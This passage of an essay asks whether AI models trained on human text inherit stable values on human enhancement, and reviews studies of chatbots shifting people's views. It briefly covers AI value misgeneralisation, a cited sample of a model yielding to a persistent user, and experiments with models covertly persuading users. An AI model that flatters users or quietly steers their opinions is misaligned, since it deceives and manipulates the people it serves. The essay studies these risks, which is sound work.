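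*If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers whether training on human text makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts. It answers, "Yes, but this doesn't help much", because an AI could end up with drives only loosely related to those concepts. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critique of the book, doubts that past training could be such a poor guide to what a system will want. The two sides may partly be discussing different kinds of AI. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute that ends up mostly pessimistic, tries to reconcile them partly by asking how much autonomy and supervision each assumes. A chatbot answering a parent's question is working fairly close to its training text, while an autonomous system inventing new brain implants would be much further from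 it.

Radical enhancement also complicates the comparison. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, and there are indeed about eight billion people. But in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one speaker asks why people who found a better format for themselves would bother to keep DNA. If everyone uploaded their minds, no human genes would spread, which would be a complete failure by the measure of natural selection, though many transhumanists would call it progress.

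### Testing the argument on enhancement

The argument seems at first to hold for the parent's question about editing an embryo for intelligence, since the models on the AI Roundtable raised many of the considerations philosophers raise.

But the argument only concludes that learned values will carry over, which leaves open what those values are. When nearly all the text agrees, for example that doctors shouldn't lie to patients for money, wide coverage probably gives a model the value and also helps it to apply the value in new cases. The text on embryo editing doesn't agree. Suppose that 60% of the documents that ask whether a safe edit for intelligence is permissible go on to answer yes, and 40% answer no. If a base model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average penalty in pretraining is

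penalty = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose 60% of the answers to a question about enhancement in the training text are "yes" and 40% are "no". The model's average penalty (log loss, using natural logarithms) is lowest, at about 0.67, when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the average penalty would be about 0.98. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match the split rather than favour one answer more strongly. More text with the same split would make the match more exact, but it wouldn't help settle which answer is right.

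Pope thinks current models get their values much more from training data than from their design. If so, a small amount of data, such as the example conversations developers choose for post-training, may determine a model's view of enhancement.

### The optimist's reply

An optimist can answer that people disagree too. Someone could read all of Savulescu and all of Kass and still be undecided, and nobody would say their education had failed. A model that states both cases accurately, and knows roughly who holds each view and why, has arguably learned everything it could from the text.

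Carlsmith's view of safety supports this reply. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power, and he doesn't think developers need to build an AI whose values are so good that people could safely let it run the future. A chatbot like the ones he wants would need to be honest with the parent about deletions and mosaicism, but it could let the parent judge enhancement for themselves.

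This works well when the parent only wants information, but less well when a couple ask the chatbot which of five embryos to implant, or tell an AI agent to choose a clinic and book the tests they need. The agent has to decide whether to include a test for predicted IQ, and leaving it out is also a choice. Even in conversation, a model may not stay neutral for long. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) includes a sample conversation about abortion in which the model first notes substantial arguments on several sides, but by the user's fourth message says that the evidence favours decriminalisation. The sample is an illustration rather than a finding, but a parent who kept pressing might also get a verdict.

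### A record written in advance

The claim that users seldom bring anything new is also weaker for enhancement than for most subjects. Nobody has yet written from experience about growing up with a genome edited for intelligence, or about being 200 years old. Kass and Bostrom were imagining what such lives would be like. If these technologies arrive, a model will have been trained on thousands of documents about them but hardly any by people who have used them.

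American opinion on IVF changed quickly, which shows why it might be bad for values to carry over too well. A model trained on text from 1969 might well have learned to oppose IVF. If that value had carried over perfectly, the model would have kept advising couples against IVF even after the births of healthy children had resolved many of the objections. Similarly, a model trained on hopeful essays about embryo editing could keep recommending it after edited children had fallen ill. Developers can retrain their models, but at first the new evidence would be a tiny part of a century of writing.

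### How far chatbots move people's views

A model's leaning matters more if it changes what people think. Recent experiments have measured this effect for other topics, but none of those below covered enhancement.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to be persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

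Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, did not instruct their models to persuade. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models. Most participants discussed policy proposals with their model, and the rest discussed travel. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version.

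| Experiment | Kind of influence | Change in views |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with a model told to persuade | 9.4 points out of 100 on average, and an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive design |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations |
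| Hewitt and colleagues | One conversation with no instruction to persuade | 0.94 to 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale, without subtracting changes in the control group |
| Lyu and colleagues | 20 dilemmas discussed with a model committed to one moral theory | 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations between the groups, and 0.53 to 0.73 two weeks later |

The result for quiet persuasion is reassuring. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, quiet persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and it never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. A leaning on enhancement would probably have little effect on people who use chatbots to plan holidays.

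A couple choosing an embryo, by contrast, raise the subject themselves and want advice. The 21-point effect is still too high an estimate for them, since that chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice model shifted users' opinions on feminism in its own direction without being told to persuade them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people even without an argument. A bare recommendation about an embryo might therefore sway some parents.

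Influence is not always harmful. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier events at which citizens had studied balanced materials, questioned experts and debated the same proposals. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction after conversations with a chatbot as after those events. This supports the optimist, since a chatbot might help parents reach the view they would have reached after careful discussion. But the proposals were about taxes, energy, voting and chatbots, so the result may not extend to questions about embryos.

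Lyu and colleagues' second experiment is the most relevant to bioconservatism. In it, 274 Americans worked through the dilemmas alone or with one of the two models, then judged 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. The rule-based model made people more reluctant to cause harm, and that reluctance was associated with less support for nearly all the policies. The consequence-based model had no consistent effect of this kind. So a model with a strong omission bias might make people less supportive of legalising germline editing without ever mentioning it. However, the link between reluctance and policy views is statistical, and the sample was small.

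### Why a shared leaning matters

Human advisers have leanings too, but these can cancel out across advisers. Suppose that 10,000 fertility counsellors lean for or against embryo editing independently of one another, and that a typical leaning changes a couple's chance of choosing it by 10 percentage points. The typical net effect across all their clients is 10 / √10,000, or 0.1 points, which is about 100 decisions among 100,000 couples. If all the couples instead consulted one model with a 10-point leaning, it would change 10,000 decisions.

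Real counsellors read the same textbooks, so their leanings would not cancel out completely. Couples can also choose between several chatbots, but those models learned from much of the same text and tend to vary less in their answers than people do. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's views. A second chatbot's answer may therefore be less independent of the first than it seems.

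A shared leaning could also strengthen itself. Despite his optimism, Pope thinks the long-term effects of training new models on the output of current ones may be hard to predict. If people post chatbots' advice about embryos online, or developers use it as example conversations, a slight leaning in today's models could enter the text that later models learn from.
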